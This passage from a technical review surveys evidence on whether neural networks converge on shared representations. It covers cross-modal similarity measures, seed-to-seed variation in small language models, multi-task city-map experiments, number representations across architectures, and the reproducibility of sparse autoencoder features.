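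The researchers then reduced each model's vectors to their main directions of variation. With only the three strongest directions, the RSA score for DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA-3B was 0.75. It fell to 0.55 when they included all the others. For pairs of models from the same modality, the score fell by 0.02 or less. Models of the same modality therefore share the weaker directions, so these directions are not just noise.

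Koepke and colleagues conclude that the modalities share a coarse layout but organise the details differently. They compare this to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea that each species lives in its own *Umwelt*, or perceptual world. For example, a tick responds to warmth and a bat to echoes.

Some of their figures fit this conclusion less well. Within single ImageNet classes, where the distinctions are finest, the cross-modal pairs reached 77 to 85 per cent of the level for two image models. Between the averages of whole classes, they scored 0.79, about 84 per cent of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of image models. Relative to pairs of image models, the cross-modal pairs therefore agreed about as well within classes as between classes. The shortfall was largest for the ordering of all pictures at once, so fine detail alone doesn't explain it.

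### Has the trend continued?

The Platonic hypothesis predicts that newer models will match image models better than older ones did. Koepke and colleagues fitted a line relating test scores to similarity to the image model DINOv2 for 19 models from the original study. They then checked how well this line predicted the similarity of 36 newer models. Their measure, *R*², is 1 if the predictions are perfect, 0 if they are no better than using the newer models' average, and negative if they are worse than that.

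On a test of common sense and a test of text prediction, *R*² was 0.30 and 0.49, so the old trend partly continued. On four tests of science, mathematics, general knowledge and logic, *R*² was between −0.58 and −1.75, and models with better scores did not resemble DINOv2 more. Further training to follow instructions or to reason does not explain this, because recent models without such training also departed from the line. With calibrated RSA and CKA, the line did not fit on any of the six tests.

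A negative *R*² means that a rising line predicts the newer models' similarity to image models less accurately than their average score does. This can happen when the scores are all about the same, so it does not mean that newer models are becoming less similar to image models. The result shows a plateau, which could have several causes. Koepke and colleagues improved only the language models and kept the image models fixed, so the image models may be limiting the scores. They tried four sizes of DINOv2 but did not improve the language and image models together.

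The short Wikipedia captions may be another limit. Two language models from different families had an RSA score of only 0.75 on them, compared with 0.92 to 0.99 for language models on longer descriptions of the same pictures. If the captions contain too little information, a better language model can't extract more. The plateau is therefore evidence against the prediction that stronger language models will keep becoming more similar to today's image models, but weaker evidence against convergence in general.

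### Which items are linked, and how far apart they are

Gröger and colleagues had compared local measures with global ones. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this comparison changed two things at once. Nearest-neighbour overlap is local and depends only on *which* items are near each other, while CKA is global and also depends on *how* similar they are. Separating the two differences required a global measure that ignores the sizes of distances.

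The comparison uses a *minimum spanning tree* for each model. The procedure starts with all items unconnected and considers the possible links from shortest to longest, adding a link only if it joins two groups that are still separate. It ends when all the items are connected, which always takes *n* − 1 links for *n* items. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common.

For the six animals, each tree has five links. The habitat model first joins the penguin to the sea turtle and the ostrich to the tortoise, then attaches the dolphin and the camel, and finally connects the sea animals to the land animals. The ancestry model first joins the three pairs of relatives. Several links are equally long, but the trees share three of their five links no matter how one breaks the ties, so the score is 0.60. Shuffling the names would give an average score of 2/*n*, where *n*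 is the number of items. That is 0.33 for six animals and about 0.002 for 1,024 items.

To bring distances back in, You and colleagues divided each model's distances by a typical large distance and gave every shared link the weight

*w* = exp( −|log *D*<sub>X</sub> − log *D*<sub>Y</sub>| / *τ* ),

where *D*<sub>X</sub> and *D*<sub>Y</sub> are the lengths of the link in the two models. A smaller *τ* makes the test stricter. If *τ* is 1, the weight is just the shorter length divided by the longer, so a link twice as long in one model as in the other counts half. They applied the same weights to shared nearest neighbours.

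After calibration, You and colleagues found that the overlap of neighbours and of trees generally increased with the models' capability. As they required closer agreement on distances, both scores fell and the increase with capability flattened out. They conclude that models converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them. They found the same pattern with videos and text.

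Failing the strictest version of this test means little, because almost no pair of models could pass it. With *τ* = 0.0001, a link whose length differs by 1 per cent between the models counts for practically nothing. Even with *τ* = 0.01, it counts for only 0.37. The gradual weakening of the result as the test becomes stricter is more informative.

Shi and colleagues question whether the tree is a global measure. Every minimum spanning tree contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In the image–language pairs they examined, these links made up about 88 per cent of the links that two trees shared, so the tree score mostly repeats mKNN with a single neighbour. Trees can also share links without sharing nearest neighbours. In the example with the animals, the trees share three links although no item has the same nearest neighbour in both models. In the real data, the trees shared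 more of these other links than chance would produce, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that the number grows with model size, so the evidence for convergence in global relations is thin.

### Different tests of the same models

Shi and colleagues think these studies disagree mainly because some use stricter tests than others. One test is stricter than another if every pair of models that passes the first must also pass the second. For example, if every distance in one model is the square root of the corresponding distance in another, distances of 4 and 9 become 2 and 3. The models fail a test that requires equal proportions, but they pass any test that depends only on the order of the distances, including tests of nearest neighbours and spanning trees.

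The tests form a *lattice* rather than a single ranking, because in some pairs neither test implies the other. Two models can have the same spanning tree but different sets of neighbours, or the same neighbours but different spanning trees. The table lists the main tests, starting with the strictest, except that the last two rows, on neighbours and trees, are on separate branches and can't be ranked against each other.

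| What has to match exactly | Related score | Result for image and language models |
|---|---|---|
| all distances, apart from one common scale | CKA | above chance; whether it grows with capability is in dispute |
| the order of all distances | RSA | well below the level for two image models |
| each item's nearest neighbours | mKNN | grows with capability for the nearest 1 per cent; close to zero for the nearest 10 of 15 million |
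| the links of the spanning tree | tree overlap | grows with capability, mostly through nearest neighbours |

The strict ordering holds for perfect agreement, but actual scores are partial, and a CKA of 0.6 doesn't guarantee any particular mKNN score. Still, the lattice shows how far the original claim went beyond its evidence. The idealised proof by Huh and colleagues has networks agreeing on all distances, which is the strictest requirement, while their experiments mostly measured shared neighbours, one of the most lenient.

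Shi and colleagues also suggest why the order of distances might match when the distances themselves do not. In a simplified mathematical model, they prove that two learners with different training objectives learn the same relation between items but express it through different increasing functions, much like the square root in the example. Experiments within that model confirmed the main predictions, but several of them failed in real networks, so this is at most part of the explanation.

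Gröger and colleagues and Shi and colleagues apply the same measure to the same kind of data but disagree about whether the increase in that measure is real. The dispute is over how to correct for the choice of layers, and a larger study with layers fixed in advance could settle it.

### Models of molecules and materials

In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared nearly sixty models that predict the behaviour of molecules, materials and proteins. The models had similar representations of small molecules, even though some take a molecule as a string of symbols and others as a graph or as atoms in three-dimensional space. Models that predict the forces between atoms also became more alike as their predictions improved.

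This is a favourable case for the Platonic hypothesis, since the different formats describe the same physical object and leave out relatively little. But when the researchers tested structures very unlike those in the training data, nearly all the models collapsed onto representations that contained little information. Models can therefore be similar because they fail in the same way, so similarity scores should be read alongside a measure of performance.

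### Similar to each other, or true to the world?

Suppose an image model places all pictures of horses in one region, along with a few blurred pictures of cows at dusk. A vector in that region could stand for "horse" or for "horse or cow at dusk", because the correlations between pictures and vectors fit both interpretations. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*. If a second model made the same mistakes, the two would match perfectly, but the match would not show which interpretation is right.

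*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) challenges the Platonic hypothesis, arguing that methods based on covariance cannot determine what a representation is about, and so cannot show that models converge on a representation of reality. It also suggests, citing Gröger and colleagues, that some of the reported alignment may be spurious correlation. That may be true of the growth in CKA, but not of the agreement as a whole, which exceeded chance in all 204 pairs. As a remedy, the paper recommends studying how systems use their representations in tasks, which is close to Yetman's requirement that a representation play a causal part in behaviour.

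*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that vectors from different modalities align, but calls the Platonic claim unmotivated. Huh and colleagues describe the world by a probability distribution over events, and the 2026 paper argues that representations could not converge to a distribution, because a distribution is not itself a representation. Huh and colleagues can answer that their proof gives a definite endpoint, the table of dot products that reflects how often events occur together. But they prove this only for the idealised world, and they call it one candidate among others.

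This affects what we can infer from the similarity between models, but not whether they are similar. If ten language models all represent two concepts as closely related, that alone is weak evidence that the relation exists outside their training text.

### Two language models

Pairs of language models agree far more than image–language pairs do. Koepke and colleagues gave six language models from several families the same long descriptions of ImageNet pictures, and RSA scores within single classes were between 0.94 and 0.98. This means the models agreed even on fine distinctions between pictures of the same class. Part of the reason must be that they processed the same text, which already put every detail into words.

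These scores show that models agree, but not that agreement grows with capability. A score of 0.98 leaves little room for growth. The direct evidence that agreement grows among language models comes from the comparisons by Xu and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues.

The objections to CKA mostly do not apply to these two studies. Xu and colleagues used RSA on one fixed layer, and Hu and colleagues used debiased CKA for their general comparison of models. The plateau that Koepke and colleagues found was in similarity to an image model, DINOv2, so it does not imply a plateau in similarity between language models. Two language models could keep becoming more alike while neither becomes more similar to DINOv2.

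It is harder to identify why similarity grows between language models than between image models and language models. More capable models have usually trained on more text, and two companies' training data overlap more as they each use more of the public web. Language models could therefore become more alike because they model the world better, because they model the same text better, or because their training texts become more alike.

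## Does training on the same data lead to the same conceptual structure?

The language models companies release differ in training text, design, size and starting weights at once, so comparing them cannot show which of these makes them alike. Some researchers therefore train small models themselves and vary only one or two things. The simplest such experiment repeats a training run with a new *random seed*, the number that sets the run's random elements, such as the starting weights and the order of the data.

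### Ten runs of the same model

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine more copies of each of the five smallest Pythia models, for a total of ten runs per size including the originals. These models have between 14 and 410 million parameters. Every run used the same collection of English documents, the Pile. Each new seed changed both the starting weights and the order of the documents, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

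Overall accuracy hardly depended on the seed. On four tests where all the models did better than guessing, only two of the 50 runs ended more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Both were 410-million-parameter models that had sudden jumps in prediction error during training.

The researchers also trained small classifiers to recover linguistic information from the models' representations, such as a word's part of speech or a text's topic. Across seven such tasks, runs of the same size gave similar results. But similar results don't show that the runs arrange words in the same way, since the habitat and ancestry models of the six animals would do equally well on such a test. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the classifiers' directions in representation space, but only between successive stages of a single run.

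The answers to individual questions were much less stable. The researchers compared each run with a reference run using Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance. From about step 10,000 of the 143,000 training steps, κ stayed near 0.5. If the answers are spread evenly over four options, two runs agree on 25 per cent of questions by chance, and a κ of 0.5 means that they agree on

0.25 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.625

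of them. They therefore differ on more than a third of the questions, although their overall scores are nearly the same. Statisticians call this the *Rashomon effect*: equally accurate models disagree on individual cases. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same crime.

A model's answers between steps 1,000 and 10,000 also agreed with its own final answers at about 0.5, so changing the seed altered the answers about as much as most of a training run did. But these models are weak, and a small disturbance can change a model's answer when its preference for one option is slight. Larger models may be more consistent.

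Agreement between seeds was highest around step 1,000, at about 0.7, when the models had just begun to do better than guessing. The researchers suspect all the runs were choosing the same wrong default answers at this stage.

### When the runs agree

Comparing only the chosen answers ignores how close the alternatives were. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, therefore compared the models' complete next-token predictions. They used five of the ten seeds at each size and 4,662 tokens of text from outside the training set. If *p*(*s*) and *q*(*s*) are the probabilities that two runs give to token *s*, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between their predictions is

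KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ<sub>s</sub> *p*(*s*) · log( *p*(*s*) / *q*(*s*) ).

The divergence is 0 when two runs make identical predictions and positive otherwise. Suppose that after "A penguin is a", one run gives "bird" a probability of 0.8 and "fish" 0.2, while another gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Both runs rank "bird" first, but the divergence is 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.4), or about 0.13 bits.

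The researchers averaged this divergence over positions in the text and pairs of runs, and followed it through training. They found four phases:

1. Until about step 16, little changes. Every run still gives all tokens roughly the same probability.
2. Between steps 16 and 256, agreement rises sharply. The runs learn how common each token is and largely ignore the context.
3. Between steps 256 and 2,000, agreement falls sharply. The runs begin to use context, but each does so differently.
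4. From step 2,000 onwards, agreement slowly rises again in the larger models.

In the third phase, the runs became less alike even though each was getting better at predicting text, so better prediction doesn't always make models more similar. There are presumably many ways to start using context, whereas only one table of token frequencies is correct.

In the fourth phase, runs of larger models converged again faster, while runs of the smallest models ended about as far apart as they had started. This is cleaner evidence that convergence increases with size than the comparisons of companies' models, because all these models trained on the same documents. The seeds include one of the two unstable 410-million-parameter runs, which probably lowered the agreement among the largest models. But 410 million parameters is small by current standards, and we can't tell from these runs how far the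 trend continues.

Agreement also depended on the next word. The runs agreed most when it was common, highly predictable, or a function word such as "the", "she" or "would", and less when it was a noun, verb or adjective. When it was a rare token, their predictions were further apart at the end of training than before it began. Untrained models agree only because they give every token about the same probability, so this comparison makes the result look worse than it is.

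Nouns, verbs and adjectives name most concepts, but two runs can differ in which of these words they predict without disagreeing about the concepts. For example, many nouns could follow "In the garden we saw a", and two runs could favour different ones while relating all of them to each other in the same way.

Fehlauer and colleagues found broadly the same phases when the models had to choose between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They also found the last two phases in MultiBERT, a set of models that fill in missing words. They couldn't check for the first two because MultiBERT's early training stages were not available.

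### Shared functions in different components

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) examined how a model's components contribute to its predictions. They used a tiny model with 3 million parameters and two layers, each with eight *attention heads*, which pass information from earlier tokens to later ones. They trained it four times, with different starting weights and a different data order each time.

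For each token in its context, the researchers estimated how changes to each head's weights affect both the prediction of that token and the model's overall performance. This gives each token 16 numbers, one per head. Roughly, a negative number means that the head promotes the token, and a positive number means that the head suppresses it. The researchers then mapped the tokens so that those with similar numbers lie close together.

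The maps of all four runs look very similar. Each is a long body with stripes for different kinds of token, such as word endings and tokens from repeated phrases. The stripes were largely missing early in training, so the architecture alone does not produce them. All four maps also have a protrusion of blank spaces and line breaks, which the researchers call the "spacing fin". These tokens broke away from the main body during training in only two of the runs.

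The runs also differ in their *induction heads*, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. With the second layer's heads numbered from 0 to 7, the induction heads are 6 and 7 in the first run, 0 in the second, 6 in the third, and 1 and 3 in the fourth. The numbering is arbitrary, because swapping two heads within a layer doesn't change the model's output. But some runs use one head for this function and others use two, which is a real difference in how they carry it out.

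The researchers judged the similarity of the maps mostly by eye and studied only the first run closely. In that run, a single direction accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the underlying numbers, so the maps may look alike mainly because they share this direction. Categories such as "word ending" concern the form of a text and not its meaning, so the result is little evidence about concepts such as "bird" or "tree".

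### More than one solution

Chance can affect the outcome because many different solutions usually fit the same data equally well, which is known as *underspecification*. For example, in *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch to add numbers, using only sums of at most 999. Ordinary addition fits these examples perfectly, but so does a rule that starts again from 0 on reaching 1,000, or one that does so on reaching 1,111. All three rules give 500 for 200 + 300. They give different answers for 600 + 700 (1,300, 300 and 189, respectively), but the training data contain no sums that large.

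In this experiment, the models' vectors for the numbers varied with both the seed and the *optimizer*, the procedure that adjusts the weights. With one optimizer, AdamW, a model trained with one seed eventually generalised beyond its training examples, while a model trained with another seed never did.

Longer numbers removed most of this freedom. In sums with numbers of up to nine digits, each number is split into blocks of three digits, and each block is one token. To write a block of the answer, a model has to add two blocks, include any carry from the block to the right, and drop the thousand if the total reaches 1,000. Every model therefore has to learn arithmetic that starts again at 1,000. With both optimizers, a simple classifier could use the models' learned vectors to tell almost perfectly whether a number was odd or even and what its last digit was. The experiment used only two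 seeds per optimizer, but the results differed greatly from those for shorter sums.

Two solutions can also differ internally while giving the same output for every possible input. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) describes a machine with two internal states that alternates between writing 0 and 1. A second machine behaves identically but has four states, two for each state of the first. No amount of data on their behaviour could distinguish them. But merging each pair of states turns the second machine into the first, so the two share a simplest form.

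Earlier work had shown that some types of machine always have a unique simplest form for a given behaviour. Cifuentes proves that for such types, under certain conditions, machines that behave almost identically also have almost the same simplest form. Two less restricted machines can behave identically without having even approximately related internal structures. The results for the first types suggest why separately trained networks might end up alike, but only if we assume that the networks contain such machines in close to their simplest form.

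### Seven tasks on one map

If longer sums can narrow the choice of solutions, more tasks might too. Huh and colleagues gave this as their first reason for expecting models to converge. Park (2026) tested the idea in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, using a small artificial world made up of the positions of 5,075 real cities on a flat map.

The models never received these positions. Each city had a random ID number, and the training text for the distance task consisted of lines such as "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769", which gives the distance between two cities. The six other tasks asked for the area of a triangle, an angle, a compass direction, the perimeter of a shape, whether a city lies inside a group of others, and whether two lines cross. The tasks therefore provided different training data about the same world, and a model trained on distances shared no lines of text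 with one trained on angles.

Park first trained models on one task each. The cities' vectors formed threads in models trained on the distance task, a sheet in those trained on the angle task, and separate clusters in those trained on the compass task. Yet in most of these models, a linear formula could recover the cities' coordinates from the vectors. CKA was as low as 0.48 between models trained on different tasks. Even models trained on the same task could differ noticeably with the seed. No model could learn the line-crossing task when trained on it alone.

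Training on two tasks at once made the models much more alike. CKA between models trained on different pairs of tasks was always above 0.84, even when the pairs had no task in common. It was at least 0.89 between models trained on the same pair with different seeds, so the random seed also mattered less. Adding a third task made the later layers only slightly more alike. The models also learned the line-crossing task when it was combined with any other task.

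The width of the vectors doesn't explain these scores, since random vectors with 256 numbers for each of about 4,500 cities would reach a CKA of only about 0.05. The amount of training doesn't explain them either, since every model processed 42 million lines. But the models trained on two tasks saw twice as many different lines, so the experiment doesn't completely separate the effect of more varied tasks from the effect of more varied examples.

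The idea that extra tasks rule out other arrangements also explains only part of the result. Most single-task models already contained coordinates that a linear formula could recover, so adding a second task may not have forced them to rearrange anything. Training on more tasks seems instead to have made the coordinates more prominent. In a model trained on all seven tasks, the main directions of variation show a recognisable world map without any fitting. Since CKA depends mostly on these directions, a more prominent map raises the score. Park does not settle why training on several tasks has this effect.

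A shared map also did not ensure that new facts would fit into it. Park invented 100 cities in the Atlantic, called them Atlantis, and trained the seven-task model further on examples that included them. When these examples came from the angle task, the model could also use the new cities in the other tasks, but when they came from the distance task, it could use them only for distances. Training on distance and another task together often gave worse results than training on the better of the two alone. When the further training included distances, a formula fitted to the old cities misplaced the new ones by nearly ten times as much as it did after training without distances.

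A model that had Atlantis in its data from the start placed Atlantis's cities as accurately as any others. So a model's structure can depend on when and through which task it learns a fact, as well as on the fact itself. All these networks were small and had the same architecture, and every task was geometry on a single map. Ordinary text has no single map underlying everything it describes, so additional tasks may do less to make the structures of models trained on it similar.

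### The same text in different architectures

Fu and colleagues also trained models with four different architectures on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web pages. They used the Transformer (the standard design for language models), two newer alternatives (Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2), and an older design (the LSTM). They then examined each model's vectors for the numbers from 0 to 999.

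One test of these vectors checks for patterns that repeat at regular intervals as the numbers increase, for example every 10 numbers. All four architectures and word2vec had such patterns. Even a simple count of how often each number appears in the text had them, probably because people write round numbers more often. The other test checks whether a linear classifier can sort the numbers by their last digit or into odd and even.

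A model can pass the first test and fail the second. Suppose that each of the numbers from 0 to 9 has a vector with only one entry:

| | Even numbers (0, 2, 4, 6, 8) | Odd numbers (1, 3, 5, 7, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 | 1, 1.01, 1.02, 1.03, 1.04 |
| Model B | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 | 1, 11, 21, 31, 41 |

In both models, the values for odd numbers are on average exactly 1 higher than the values for even numbers, so the alternating pattern is equally strong. In Model A, a threshold of 0.5 separates odd from even perfectly. In Model B, no single threshold classifies more than six of the ten numbers correctly, because the differences among the even numbers' values are much larger than the difference between odd and even.

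The LSTM resembled Model B. Its repeating pattern was stronger than the Transformer's, but the classifier did no better than chance. For the Transformer, κ was 0.96 for odd and even numbers and 0.85 for the last digit. Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 also did well.

The LSTM failed partly because it lacked *residual connections*, which add a layer's input to its output. Adding them raised κ to 0.85 for odd and even numbers and to 0.39 for the last digit. The original LSTM had only about half as many parameters as the Transformer, not counting the table of token vectors, but size cannot explain this improvement because residual connections add no parameters.

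The optimizer also made a difference, but its effect depended on the architecture. Using Muon, a newer optimizer, instead of AdamW raised κ for the last digit from 0.72 to 0.85 in the Transformer but lowered it slightly in Mamba-2, from 0.80 to 0.77.

To find out what in the text produces this structure, the researchers trained more Transformers after changing the text or limiting how much of it each model could use at once.

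| Change | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|
| none | 0.85 |
| at most 8 numbers can interact | 0.77 |
| context limited to 64 tokens | 0.72 |
| no two numbers can interact | 0.45 |
| context limited to 2 tokens | 0.41 |
| numbers exchanged for sequences of numbers from other documents | 0.29 |
| every number replaced at random, keeping overall frequencies | about 0 |

The repeating patterns remained after every change, including the last. Token frequencies are enough to produce them, but the structure a classifier can use also depends on the words and other numbers around each number. Comparing the models only by their repeating patterns would therefore wrongly suggest that they had all learned the same thing.

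In published models with between 124 million and 671 billion parameters, classifiers could also identify a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10 almost perfectly from its vector. These models clearly arrived at the same structure, but partly because people count in tens. When Fu and colleagues trained models on sums written in base 15, the vectors reflected remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15 instead, and in base 16 no such structure appeared. Shared ways of writing about the world, as well as shared facts, can therefore lead models to the same structure.

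### Which factors matter

Each of the five factors made a difference in at least one of these experiments.

| Factor | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|
| Data | Changing the text around numbers removed most of their usable structure (Fu and colleagues). |
| Task or objective | Single tasks produced different city maps, and pairs of tasks produced similar ones (Park). |
| Architecture | An LSTM failed to learn the structure that three other designs learned from the same text (Fu and colleagues). |
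| Scale | Runs of larger models came back together during training, while runs of the smallest did not (Fehlauer and colleagues). |
| Chance | Runs with nearly equal accuracy gave different answers to many questions (van der Wal and colleagues). |

The evidence on training objectives is the least direct. Park changed the tasks, but every model still learned by predicting the next token. The evidence on changing the objective itself is mainly theoretical, such as the proof by Shi and colleagues for a simplified model.

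The effect of a new seed also depends on the other factors. It was large for sums that fit several rules and small for sums that fit only one. In the city experiment, it shrank when the models had a second task. Language models train on an enormous variety of text, so the seed should matter less for them, at least for common words and well-documented subjects. It probably matters more for rare words and fine distinctions.

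The experiments with language models compared the runs' accuracy, predictions and components, but not how each run relates hundreds of concepts to one another, so they don't directly test whether the runs share a conceptual structure. Only the city experiment compared complete arrangements of concepts across seeds, and its concepts were points on a map. The best-supported answer is therefore that models trained on the same data usually learn much the same broad regularities, if their architectures can capture them, but can still differ on individual cases.

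## Do different models contain the same individual features?

Two models can both place the penguin near the ostrich without having any component in common. One might have a component that is active for all birds, while the other might reach the same distance through separate components for feathers, eggs and beaks. To determine whether models share components, researchers need to break the models' vectors into components. The individual entries of a vector don't serve this purpose well because they tend to respond to several unrelated things, a problem known as *polysemanticity*. Researchers therefore train an additional small network, the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), to find better components.

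### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE rewrites a representation as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry, called a *feature*, has a direction in the model's representation space. For a representation *h*, the SAE computes

*z* = σ(*W*<sub>enc</sub> *h* + *b*<sub>enc</sub>),

*ĥ* = *W*<sub>dec</sub> *z* + *b*<sub>dec</sub>.

The *encoder*, in the upper line, gives each feature an activation of zero or more. The sparsity rule σ sets nearly all of these to zero. A common rule, TopK, keeps only the *k* largest. The *decoder*, in the lower line, multiplies each feature's direction by its activation and adds up the results to get *ĥ*, the reconstruction of *h*.

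Suppose that a dictionary contains the direction (1, 0) for birds, (0, 1) for sea animals and many others, and that *k* is 2. If a model represents the penguin as (2.1, 2.9), the encoder might give "bird" an activation of 2, "sea animal" an activation of 3, and everything else 0. The decoder then returns (2, 3), with a squared error of 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. Training adjusts the SAE's weights to make this error small across millions or billions of tokens, while the language model stays fixed. No one chooses the features in advance. After training, a person or another language model names each feature by reading the passages in which it is most active and describing what they have in common.

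The usual measure of an SAE's quality is *explained variance*, the share of the representations' variance that the reconstruction recovers.

### Pairing features that are active on the same words

Features in different models can be compared by when they are active. Their directions can't be compared directly, because the two models' spaces have different axes and often different numbers of dimensions. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) ran the same web text through two models and recorded the activation of every feature at every token. It then paired each feature in one model with the feature in the other whose activations correlated with it most strongly. For example, a feature with activations of 0, 5, 0 and 3 on four tokens has a correlation of 0.99 with a feature whose activations on the same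 four tokens are 0, 9, 1 and 6.

This only works if both models split text into the same tokens, so Lan and colleagues compared close relatives, such as two Pythia models or two of Google's Gemma models. They discarded feature pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs whose most strongly activating tokens had no word in common, and cases where several features had the same partner. About 10 to 30 per cent remained.

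The researchers then tested whether the remaining features were also arranged similarly, using RSA and *singular vector canonical correlation analysis* (SVCCA). SVCCA reduces each table of directions to its main components and measures how well linear combinations of them correlate between the models. For a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for randomly paired features. The RSA score was lower, at 0.195, but still above the near-zero score for random pairs.

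In *Semantic Convergence*, Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025) studied the same two Gemma models in more detail and got similar results. SVCCA peaked at 0.73 and RSA at 0.22, both in the middle layers, while SVCCA was about 0.35 in early layers. They also combined groups of features for different subjects. Features for nature and people together scored 0.63, but features for countries and people together scored 0.03 in another pair of layers, below the 0.13 for shuffled pairs.

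The kind of stretching that separates the habitat model of the six animals from the ancestry model mostly doesn't affect SVCCA scores but does affect RSA scores, which may explain the gap between the two. Both studies therefore support the modest conclusion that, among features active on the same words, the directions are arranged in related ways in both models. They provide less evidence about features without a good partner, which were the large majority in Lan and colleagues' comparisons.

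### One model, two dictionaries

We can conclude that most features are specific to one model only if an SAE trained again on the same model would find the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested whether it would in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order. Only the random seed for the SAEs' starting weights differed.

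Both SAEs were trained on the same model, so the researchers could compare their features' directions. They used the *Hungarian algorithm*, which pairs each feature in one dictionary with exactly one in the other to maximise the average cosine similarity. They did this once with the encoder directions and once with the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both pairings. Only 42 per cent of the features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent.

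Even when Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the same Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while the most similar feature in another SAE responded to short strings of characters inside longer words. A single SAE can therefore miss a feature that another SAE finds in the same model.

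If two SAEs trained on the same model learn mostly different features, then finding different features in two models is weak evidence that the models differ. The percentages in the two kinds of study aren't directly comparable, though, because Lan and colleagues matched features by their activations, while Paulo and Belrose matched them by their directions.

Sharing a seed can also make features look more alike than they are. Google DeepMind researchers told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose suspect that this helped an earlier project match features between neighbouring layers of one model. Lan and colleagues also used Gemma Scope, but it is unclear whether the shared seed affected their results, since SAEs for models with vectors of different widths can't have identical starting weights.

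### Which features come back

Some features depend on the seed more than others. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. About 52 per cent of the features were *stable*, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs, and 10 per cent were *unstable*, meaning they reappeared in at most 5 per cent. The average feature reappeared in about three quarters of the SAEs.

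These results look much better than Paulo and Belrose's, but the dictionaries were smaller, and the test compared only decoder directions. Paulo and Belrose found that smaller dictionaries agree more.

Unstable features were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones. They also tended to respond to the form of a text. The word "substring" occurred in 39 per cent of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11 per cent for stable features. Because unstable features were active less often, Gerasimov and colleagues compared switching off some stable features with switching off four times as many unstable ones. Losing the stable features still did far more damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions.

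The instability has a pattern, too. The unstable features of one SAE lie mostly in a limited region of the space, and the unstable features of other SAEs lie in nearly the same region. The SAEs seem to divide up this region along different axes. Suppose that one SAE has three features with the directions

(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1),

and another has

(⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔) and (⅔, −⅓, ⅔).

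Both sets consist of three perpendicular directions and span the same three-dimensional space. But the highest cosine similarity between a feature in one set and a feature in the other is 0.67, just below the threshold of 0.7, so a count of matching features would show zero overlap.

Gerasimov and colleagues showed in a simulation that this can happen during training. They generated vectors from 100 known features, 80 pointing in all directions and 20 confined to a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds found the 80 almost perfectly, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The researchers stress that this is one possible mechanism and may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

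Longer training reduced the share of unstable features until it levelled off at about 8 per cent with 10 billion tokens. An older type of SAE, which penalises the sum of all activations instead of fixing how many features are active, had almost no unstable features but reconstructed the vectors less well. The researchers also built a more stable dictionary, without losing explained variance, by pooling features from several SAEs, keeping those that reappeared most often and briefly training the result.

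*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) found that SAEs need much less training data to reconstruct activations well than to learn reproducible features. The study compared the features of SAEs trained on 5 million to 50 million tokens with those of an SAE trained on 500 million. For two types of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the table shows the share of features that passed Paulo and Belrose's strict test.

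| Training tokens | BatchTopK (a variant of TopK) | ReLU (the older type) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Even the SAEs trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the vectors nearly as well as those trained on 500 million. These shares may overstate how well SAEs with different seeds would match. In two of Ghosh and colleagues' three example pairs, the matched feature has the same number in both dictionaries (2782 in one pair, 1507 in the other), which suggests that the SAEs started from the same weights.

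Ghosh and colleagues also prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data end up with the same features if four conditions hold. The SAEs must be trained on the same objective, their samples must be representative, training must come close to the best solution, and there must be only one best dictionary, apart from the order of its entries. The example with three directions shows how the last condition can fail.

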